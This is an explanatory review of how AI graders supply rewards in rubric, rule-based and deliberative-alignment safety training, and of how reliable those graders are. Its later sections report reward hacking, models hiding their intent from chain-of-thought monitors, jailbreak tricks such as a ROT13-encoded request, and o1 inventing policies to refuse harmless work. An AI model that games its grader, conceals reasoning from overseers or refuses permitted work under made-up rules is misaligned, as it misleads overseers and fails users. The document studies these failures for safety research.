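# What rubric-graded and specification-graded reinforcement learning shows about the reliability of AI judges

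## How rubric-graded and specification-graded training works

Rubric-graded and specification-graded reinforcement learning both train a language model using rewards from a second language model. The model in training, called the policy, answers prompts. The second model, called the grader, scores each answer against written criteria, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the rubric version, the criteria are a weighted list, usually specific to one prompt. A medical question might have a dozen items, such as "names the likely diagnosis". In the specification version, the criteria are a longer document, often about safety, that covers many prompts. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality the developers want, which nobody measures directly during training.

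Developers use graders for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice or making a well-judged refusal. Maths problems have final numbers and code has tests, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes how training on such checks drove much of the progress in reasoning models. Grader-based training has also reached large production systems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) names Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though often only in part.

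In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The model produced a single number without reasons, and changing the standards meant collecting comparisons again. Wolfe points out that this suited safety work badly because safety rules change often. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, instead had a model judge answers by a short list of written principles. Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment, both from OpenAI in 2024, brought detailed rules and whole safety policies into the reward, and from 2025 researchers trained models on rubrics for individual prompts. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, except that a constitution is general and a rubric is fitted to a single prompt. Wolfe says judging by written principles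 works only in domains where the grader is known to perform well, though that is hard to establish.

### From scores to a changed policy

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's later work on reasoning. The grader scores every answer in the group. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each:

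advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, as described in *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update does not separate the sentences that raised the score from the rest.

Using the group mean lets GRPO train with less memory and computation than PPO, an earlier algorithm. PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer should do, whereas GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. GRPO also limits how far the policy moves in two ways. The objective clips the change in each token's probability, so that moving it very far in one update brings no further benefit. The objective also includes a penalty that grows with the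 KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Developers set the strength of this penalty, and it varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. After each update, the changed policy generates new answers and the process repeats.

A grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm here, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. Only errors that favour one answer over the others matter.

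### The rubric reward, with an example

A standard form of the rubric reward appears in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should do, and the answer earns the weight of each one it meets. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and the answer earns the absolute value of the weight for each fault it avoids.

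reward = (weights of merits met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of the sizes of all weights)

A rubric might have two criteria weighted 5 and 3 and a fault weighted −2. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly marks the second criterion as met, this false credit raises the score to (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0, the same score as a perfect answer.

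Suppose a group contains that answer, A, and three others that the grader scores accurately. B meets both criteria and doesn't have the fault. C meets both but has the fault. D meets only the first and has the fault.

| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward after the false credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.28 | 1.0 | +0.86 |
| B | 1.0 | +1.39 | 1.0 | +0.86 |
| C | 0.8 | +0.28 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
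| D | 0.5 | −1.39 | 0.5 | −1.59 |

With correct grading, A scores a little below average, so training would mildly discourage it. If the grader wrongly credits A with one criterion, training strongly encourages it instead. The error also affects the answers that the grader scored correctly. B, the only flawless answer, loses more than a third of its advantage, and the update now pushes the policy away from C, even though C meets the criterion that A misses.

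Papers differ in the denominator they use. *RAR^2* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, divides by the positive weights alone and subtracts points for faults, which gives A a correct score of 5/8 and C a score of 6/8. Under standard GRPO, the choice of denominator has no effect, because for a fixed rubric one score is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, and the normalisation removes both differences. The choice does change the size of the updates under Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains in its survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers.

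That division can also amplify grading errors. If four answers of identical quality all deserve 0.7, and the grader wrongly gives one of them credit on a trivial criterion, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, however small the criterion's weight. Real differences between answers usually dilute this effect, but inconsistent grading is common. *RAR^2* had a grader judge the same answers several times during training. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. A developer who asks for each verdict only once cannot distinguish this instability from a real difference between answers.

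### What an agreement figure measures

Developers usually check a grader before training with it. They collect a fixed set of answers and measure static agreement, which is how often the grader's verdicts match those of people or stronger models. *R^3* (2026), a paper on robots that reason in words, is typical. Three human annotators judged 100 answers that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. The grader matched the human majority on 90 of them, while individual annotators averaged 94.7. The paper concludes that its reward signal is reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues report a headline figure of 92% for the stronger main grader they trained against, also measured on answers that the policy wrote before its rubric training.

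A developer needs something else, which is reliability under optimisation: whether the verdicts stay accurate while a policy trains to score highly on them. It is easy to see why people expect the one to deliver the other. If a grader's errors fall at random, they mostly slow things down. Gupta and Joshi give the factor as one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, so a grader that errs on 8% of cases in each direction leaves 84% of the learning signal, pointing the right way. In one experiment they cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on a maths benchmark even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. It reached 76% with clean rewards. (A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance is not universal.)

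However, graders' errors have patterns, and a policy can learn them. Suppose a grader judges some criterion correctly on 92% of ordinary answers. Of the 8% it gets wrong, 5 points come from crediting answers that mention the right topic without making the required claim, and the other 3 are scattered. These topic-only answers earn as much reward as correct ones and are probably easier to write. If training raised their share from 5% to half of all answers, the grader would be wrong on about 52% of answers, even though its verdict on any given answer had not changed. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled version of this on arithmetic tasks, where training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits their general finding that the structure of a grader's errors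 matters more than their rate.

Even when the policy has no trick to learn for fooling the grader, optimisation changes which grading errors matter. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the known result that ideal training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), up to normalisation. If the answers' grader scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth ends up with about 63% of the trained policy's probability and the bottom half with less than 1%. A static test on ordinary answers gives each tenth equal weight, so a grader that misranks its best-scoring answers can lose little in the test but most of the value of training. Their calculations also show that a grader which ranks only the top 10% correctly can come close to the ideal result with moderate optimisation.

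Telling excellent responses from good ones is also what graders tend to do worst. When Zhang and colleagues compared first-draft rubrics with the preferences of a stronger judge, the rubric scores picked the same winner in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. They counted ties as wrong, and rubrics produce many ties among good answers, so the second figure does not mean the rubrics did worse than chance. A tie gives the policy no training signal, which is a milder failure than teaching it the wrong thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found a similar weakness in a model that judged video clips of simulated robots. The model matched human ratings on poor performances and was least reliable at separating a good policy from a very good one.

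The answers also move outside the range the static test covered, and better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

Checking a grader is more informative with answers from the end of training than with answers from before it. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, sampled 2,000 interactions from the final policy and had a model from another developer rescore them. The two graders' overall rewards correlated at 0.91, and their safety verdicts agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both models could still be making the same mistakes. By one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine frontier judges provide about as much independent information as two.

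### Overoptimisation in reward models

Researchers first measured the gap between score and quality on reward models, the older kind of grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

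Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). In best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score from n samples, it followed d(α − βd). (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above.) In both formulas, α reflects how much the gold score gains from early optimisation, and β how quickly those gains shrink as d grows. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls as the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparison data also helped. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early.

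Gao and colleagues note that selecting answers by a noisy score partly selects for luck, so the real gain is smaller than the apparent one, but under simple assumptions about the noise there should still be a gain. They attribute declines in real quality to answers drifting outside the range where the proxy learned its correlations. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a proxy that has only seen answers shorter than that will keep rewarding length. They did not study policies that actively manipulate their grader, because their models were not capable of it, and they warned that their laws might break down for models that are.

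*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the proxy. The amount of optimisation a proxy can withstand therefore grows very slowly with data, and doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. A prompted grader that reads a rubric has no such dataset, so none of these formulas carries over directly, but the shape of the curve seems to. On medical and financial prompts, Zhang and colleagues saw policies trained on first-draft rubrics peak early and then get worse, both in head-to-head comparisons and on benchmarks. Refining the rubrics on several pairs of strong, varied answers delayed the decline until late in training.

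### From a better model to a trustworthy grader

Many rubric-trained and specification-trained models improved by the measures their developers chose, which is some evidence that their graders were reliable. Training against a grader is a harsher test than any fixed set of answers, because the policy drifts towards whatever the grader rewards, including its errors. A grader with serious exploitable errors should therefore have produced a worse model, and Gupta and Joshi collect several cases in which a faulty grader wrecked a policy. But the apparent improvement has at least three other explanations.

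If the same grader is used for training and evaluation, any error the policy learned to exploit recurs in the evaluation and looks like progress. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which gains under a model's own grading might not transfer to stronger evaluators. Overlap can also be partial, and even deliberate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. This design isolates the effect of better rubrics but cannot reveal GPT-4.1's blind spots, so they added benchmarks with expert-written rubrics. A rubric alone offers little protection. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked answers to medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. The finding does not transfer exactly to training, because a trained policy is usually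 a different model from its grader, but a policy trained on one judge's verdicts for a whole run may well learn to write what that judge favours.

When a model improves under rubric training, the gain may come from the rubric or the training data rather than the grader. Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a Qwen maths model on random rewards, and on rewards for wrong answers, and its score on a standard benchmark rose noticeably both times; a Llama model gained little or got worse. The paper attributes this to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems in its earlier training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model on a maths instruction followed by random tokens, with rewards decided by a coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The updates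 brought out an ability the model already had, so the gain was not evidence of a good grader. These are maths experiments, and rubric training may not behave the same way, but they suggest that a control run with random rewards is worthwhile. Rubrics also make it harder to credit the grader, because they can supply the knowledge needed to judge an answer. In their instructions to a rubric-writing model, Zhang and colleagues reject the criterion "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and accept the version that adds "is Ottawa". This is sensible advice, but it means the grader no longer needs to know the answer. If the policy then improves, much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the rubric, often a stronger model or a physician.

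Or the task may have been easy to check. Finding "Ottawa" in a paragraph is much easier than deciding whether an argument holds, and a grader can pass thousands of tests like the first without being tested on arguments. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier wrongly rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter.

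## Rule-based rewards: yes-or-no questions about refusals

A grader is more likely to be right if developers ask it only easy questions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety-training method that OpenAI built around this idea. The method trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests in a particular style and to answer harmless ones. Its grader answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user, rather than rating the response as a whole.

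OpenAI trained GPT-4 with an earlier version of rule-based rewards. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a GPT-4 classifier that read a rubric and sorted each response into one of four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in the wrong style, a response with disallowed content, or a safe answer. OpenAI used the classification as an extra reward on some of the training prompts. The 2024 method replaces that single multiple-choice question with 21 yes-or-no questions.

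### From a policy to a reward

People first write two documents, a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories. The experiments used a simplified one that covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice get a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm gets a soft refusal, in which the model acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but doesn't provide any method. Harmless requests get a full answer, even borderline ones such as a request to classify a hateful text.

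The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains judgmental language" or "refers to a policy, law or ethical code". The same proposition can count for or against a response. Encouraging the user to get professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a fault in a hard one. Ranking rules use the propositions to sort responses into five classes, with ideal responses at the top and disallowed content at the bottom.

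For each proposition, the grader received a few-shot prompt (one with worked examples) and had to output "yes" or "no". The researchers used the probabilities the grader gave to those two words to turn each proposition into a number between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the relevant numbers to get a probability for each of the five classes. Together, these probabilities gave each response between 18 and 23 features, depending on its type. The grader was a model fine-tuned only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content with higher precision.

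A linear formula turns the features into a reward and adds it to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses with a known ranking, so they had a model write them to order. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, it wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with chosen faults, and one response with the disallowed content. They did this for about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights with a hinge loss on every pair:

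loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse response − total reward of better response)

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal 0.5 and working malware 2.0. Without rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the grader puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.95 for the malware and 0.05 for the refusal, a weight of about −2.8 on that feature brings the loss to zero, because the refusal then leads by a full point. Fitting doesn't increase the weight's size beyond that, and the helpfulness model still influences the rest of the ranking. When the researchers set the weights by hand instead, their models generally refused harmless requests more often, though some were also safer. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

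### Why the researchers used small questions

Mu and colleagues had observed that language models classify more accurately when they get one specific task, such as spotting an apology, than when they must rate a response against a long policy. They give no figures for this, and none of their experiments pits the small questions against a single overall rating. Later work at OpenAI points the same way. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, gave a much stronger grader the whole of OpenAI's behaviour document. In theory that was all it needed, but they found that adding a short rubric for each prompt still made the grading more accurate. (This is Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, a different person from the Wolfe cited earlier.)

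Human annotators have the same trouble with broad instructions. In one experiment, annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Lilian Weng, who co-wrote the paper, told VentureBeat (*AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*) that people can't follow an instruction to pick the safer response because "safe is subjective". Narrowing the instructions eventually produces the same rules that the model gets.

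Constitutional AI had left the grader to decide what "less harmful" meant. With propositions, that decision moves to the people who write the policy.

### How accurate the grader was

The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and checked graders of four sizes against the labels, the largest comparable in size to GPT-4. The table also gives ranking errors, the share of comparisons in which a flawed response received a higher fitted reward than the ideal one.

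| Grader | Training compute, relative to largest | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Accuracy varied a lot by question. The largest grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language and 98.3% about statements of inability to comply. It did worst, at 82.9%, on whether a response fully complied, which the paper defines as giving a "complete and accurate response". That question can require the grader to know whether an answer is correct, while most of the others only require it to notice something in the text.

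Accuracy also overstates how good a grader is when the feature it checks for is rare. On disallowed content, the extra-small grader scored 7.4% and the small one 92.5%. These add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. If that is what happened, a grader could score about 92.5% without reading the response, and the largest grader, at 96.9%, removed a little over half of the remaining errors. Larger graders were not always more accurate. On statements of inability, the small grader scored 94.4% and the medium one 29.1%.

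A grader less accurate than a coin toss could still rank hard refusals correctly about 95% of the time, probably because of the linear fit. If the grader gives slightly different probabilities to good and bad responses, a large weight magnifies the difference, and if it consistently gets a question backwards, a weight of the opposite sign corrects for that. The ranking test also favored the grader, because the researchers had used the propositions, among other filters, to check that the made-to-order responses had the intended traits.

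All these figures measure agreement on a fixed set of responses, not how reliable the grader is when a model is trained to maximise its scores. The 518 responses were synthetic, and the researchers tuned the grader's prompts by hand against the same set.

### What happened when the grader was weak

Mu and colleagues trained medium-sized policies against graders of different sizes, then assessed all of them with the largest grader. Safety was about the same whichever grader they trained against, but over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) fell as the grader got larger.

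This fits the ranking errors. The extra-small grader made few mistakes about hard refusals but misranked a third of the comparisons on harmless prompts, so it mainly encouraged refusing. Policies trained with it learned to refuse, and to do so in good style. Policies trained with mid-sized graders refused less often but in poorer style, and only the largest grader produced both good style and few needless refusals. A developer who tracked only unsafe content would have seen almost no difference between the worst grader and the best.

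### The comparison with human safety data

The main experiment compared three large models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second was also trained on safety ratings from annotators who had spent months labelling similar prompts, and the third was trained with rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the responses in shuffled order, without seeing which model had written them. They used 283 prompts that the models should answer and 70 that should get a hard refusal.

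| Model | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained on human data was the safest, producing no disallowed content in this test, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. In one of the paper's examples, it declined to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Rule-based rewards had the highest F1 score. Their lead over human data is well outside the margin of error, but their 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only model is only slightly larger than its standard error.

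Whether this is a good balance depends on how harmful an unsafe answer is. F1 weights the two columns equally, which is why a model with no safety training scores higher than the one that never gave an unsafe answer. The safety column also understates how often models failed on dangerous prompts. Its standard errors fit a percentage of all the responses, most of them to harmless prompts, rather than of the 70 responses to dangerous ones. On that reading, the model trained with rule-based rewards gave roughly ten unsafe answers. If all of them were responses to the 70 dangerous prompts, it failed on about one in seven. Compared with the human-data model, it gave about ten more unsafe answers and about 35 fewer needless refusals. That may be a good trade for a general chatbot, but it would be a poor one if the unsafe answers concerned weapons.

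The result also doesn't show that the AI grader judged responses better than people did, because training used the two sets of judgments differently. The grader scored each new response directly, while the human ratings made up about 1% of the data for a reward model, which then had to infer the rules. The first model trained on the human data refused every harmless request in the test set, because only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a refusal that annotators had marked as bad. The researchers replaced some responses with refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the corrected model. Some of its remaining caution may come from the same imbalance, which could make a model over-cautious even if the annotators rated every response correctly.

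Rule-based rewards did need far less human labelling. When the researchers cut the human data to 518 responses, to match the rule-based method, the resulting model did slightly worse than the full human baseline on both safety and over-refusal. (The annotators in the two cases were different people, so Mu and colleagues call this a ballpark estimate.)

### Whether the policy had learned to please its grader

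The automated evaluation used the same propositions as the training reward, so, as the paper concedes, any blind spot in the grader would affect both. The test prompts were new and the evaluation dropped the fitted weights, but neither change removes the grader's errors. The human evaluation is the main answer to this problem, and it also ranked rule-based rewards first. However, the judges belonged to the team that developed the method, and they may sometimes have recognised their model. In the paper's examples, it refuses two quite different requests with identical words, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

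The researchers also used outside graders. On XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the rule-based model answered 99.5% and the human-data model 95.5%, as graded by GPT-4 using the benchmark's instructions. For safety, the researchers scored responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with their own propositions and with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

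| Model | Unsafe according to the propositions | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Human safety data | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The table gives no sign of serious reward hacking. Both graders rank the models in the same order, though Llama Guard is more lenient than the other grader on the helpful-only model and slightly stricter on the rule-based one. This reversal is probably because Llama Guard flags about 1% of responses whatever they contain. A policy that had learned to avoid whatever its training grader detects would produce roughly the same pattern, but the human-data model also shows it and never trained against the propositions.

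The propositions were also hard for a policy to exploit. A policy rewarded for a brief apology and a statement of inability can get the reward most easily by writing them. The obvious exploit would be to refuse everything, but the rules penalise refusals on harmless prompts, and the helpfulness model also scores the answer. When the researchers removed the helpfulness score from the safety-related prompts, over-refusal rose slightly.

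Another possibility is that the gains came from the training data. Before reinforcement learning, the rule-based model had also trained on ideal responses written to order. Experiments on medium-sized models separate the two effects, with the large grader's propositions supplying the scores. (Two column headings in the paper's appendix seem to have swapped places, and the order here follows its text.)

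| Training | Ideal refusal style | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0.0% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Ideal responses, no rule-based reward | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rule-based reward, no ideal responses | 61.7% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Human safety data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety data and rule-based reward | 83.5% | 96.2% | 91.7% |

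The ideal responses alone account for nearly half of the safety gain, but none of the improvement in refusal style remained after reinforcement learning without the grader's reward, so the grader contributed something that those responses could not. Human data still produced the best refusal style, even when the propositions were used to score it.

The hardest judgment in the system was whether a prompt called for a refusal at all. This had to be decided before any of the yes-or-no questions, because the rules for ranking a response depend on it. The rule-based runs used automatic labels for this, and human labels agreed with them on 85% of the prompts marked as harmless and 90% of those marked for hard refusal. If the label is wrong, a grader can identify an apology perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

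Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour that can be broken down into explicit, easily judged rules. They expect difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For these, they suggest using rules for simple requirements ("don't use slang") and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. They also warn that using models instead of people to give safety feedback reduces human supervision and could magnify the grading model's biases.

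### What OpenAI did with the method

OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using it. A year later, in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI said it had developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4 and presented a different approach, safe-completions, as the next step for GPT-5.

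The method changed because training a model either to comply or to refuse made its behaviour depend on how a request sounded. Grading errors had little to do with it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the details of a circuit to ignite a firework compound. It gave full instructions for one wording and refused another that asked for the same information. The newer method scores the response for safety against a written policy and separately for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A response with a safety score of zero therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. If the scores were added, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh the safety penalty.

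Yuan and colleagues also use a four-point helpfulness scale in their evaluation, where a bare hard refusal, a short apology with nothing added, gets the lowest mark. In 2024, OpenAI considered this response ideal. The 2024 grader recognised such refusals quite accurately, but OpenAI later decided that it wanted something else.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI still argues that a clear written framework matters more as models become more capable, though it doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters. It also notes that different kinds of behaviour often need different training techniques. Safe-completions were still part of its safety work in September 2026, when the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opened its chapter on model safety with them.

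## Deliberative alignment: a grader that reads the safety policy

Rule-based rewards divided a safety policy into small questions because language models were poor at judging responses against a long document. By late 2024 OpenAI had models that reason at length before they answer, and it began giving the full policy to both the grader and the model being trained. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes the method, which OpenAI used for its o-series models, including o1 and o3. The policy document, or specification, states what a model may and may not provide in a category of request, such as erotic content or illegal acts.

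### How the training works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety. Each safety prompt has a category, and the developers put that category's specification in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, then an answer. A grader that also has the specification scores these examples, and the developers keep the ones that score well. They then remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. Because the model can no longer look up the rules, it learns their content as well as how to apply them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same grader scores the model's new answers to provide the reward.

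People write the specifications but none of the example answers. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage because they expect fewer people to be qualified to label answers as models improve. OpenAI's announcement, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), contrasts the method with Constitutional AI, in which written principles were used to generate the training labels but the trained model was never given the principles themselves.

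In one example from the announcement, a user writes in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, notices the trick and works through the rules on helping with wrongdoing. It then refuses in one sentence.

### What the grader sees, and what it can't judge

The grader receives the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer when it filters examples, but only the prompt and the answer during reinforcement learning. *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, says this is because a model that loses reward for "bad thoughts" may learn to leave them out of its chain of thought and act on them anyway.

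This protection has a drawback, which *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) describes as a dilemma. If the grader sees only answers, a model can develop misaligned reasoning so long as its answers comply. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that satisfies the grader and hides its intent. The paper proposes training the model to flag deception in its own reasoning and including that flag in the reward. It's not obvious that this solves the problem, because training can distort anything that affects the reward, including the flag.

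OpenAI had a practical reason to protect the chain of thought from grading. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a frontier reasoning model often spelled out its plans to subvert a task in its chain of thought, and that a prompted GPT-4o was very effective at catching reward hacking by reading it. This monitoring works only if training hasn't taught the model to leave its plans out. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn gives the same reason for rewarding only outcomes in later training against scheming. OpenAI has also graded chains of thought by accident and published an analysis of what happened. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis.

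Even when the separation holds, the grader influences the chain of thought. Fine-tuning trains the model directly on reasoning that the grader approved, so the model learns what acceptable safety reasoning looks like before reinforcement learning begins.

Guan and colleagues want models to be "right for the right reasons", but the grader in reinforcement learning sees only the answer, so it can't check the reasons. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports cases where the reasons were wrong. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in 102,443 chains of thought and answers from o1-preview, an early version of the model. It flagged 180, and in 91 of them the model had made up a policy and then withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 declined to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would amount to cheating. A grader that sees only the answer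 can still penalise that refusal, because the request is harmless. But it gives the full reward when the model invents a rule and still reaches the right answer.

Reinforcement learning also tests the grader harder than filtering does. Filtering happens once, and the model that wrote the examples had no chance to adapt to the grader, so a mistake puts one bad example into the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to exploit a mistake that recurs. The grader therefore needs to be more reliable in the job where it has less information. Because the same grader does both jobs, it will probably reward later the faults it overlooks when filtering.

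### The results for o1

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its previous flagship. An automated grader scored the answers in the system card's tests of disallowed content.

| Test | What it counts | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | No unsafe content | 99% | 100% |
| Challenging refusals | No unsafe content | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic WildChat conversations | No unsafe content | 94.5% | 98% |
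| XSTest | Harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Text with images | No unsafe content | 99% | 96% |
| Text with images | Harmless requests answered | 48% | 96% |

The gain is large on the challenging refusals but small on XSTest, where o1-preview scored 97.6%, higher than the final o1. On prompts with images, o1 stopped refusing half of the harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers.

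OpenAI also ran four sets of jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing. The most demanding was StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that combines harmful requests with many known tricks. OpenAI scored each model on the 10% of tricks that worked best for each request, so a model can't do well by resisting only the weak ones. The o1 models improved on GPT-4o across the jailbreak tests, especially StrongREJECT. Guan and colleagues found that o1 had a better combination of StrongREJECT and XSTest results than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and that its safety training generalised strongly to situations unlike those it had trained on. This generalisation is some evidence in the grader's favour, because a model that had only learned its grader's quirks would probably generalise less well.

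Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, calls the results good but notes that people had designed these jailbreaks against models without this kind of training. New attacks could target the reasoning itself. Mowshowitz also objects that the developer uses a model to judge its own outputs inside the training loop and humans check only afterwards, so a mistake in the initial setup could become entrenched and grow. OpenAI's diagram labels the generating model and the grader separately, but two models from one developer may well make the same mistakes.

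### The missing error rate

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate for the grader. Without one, it's hard to tell why o1 still gave unsafe answers to 8% of challenging prompts. The grader may have rewarded similar answers in training, or it may have penalised them correctly without the model learning to avoid them. The two problems need different remedies, but the benchmark score is the same in both cases.

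The automated grader in the evaluation also checked answers against OpenAI's policy, so it may share blind spots with the training grader. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studied safety judges used as rewards, with two annotators also labelling 200 responses, and found that such judges share a blind spot. It argues for audits that don't rely on the judges.

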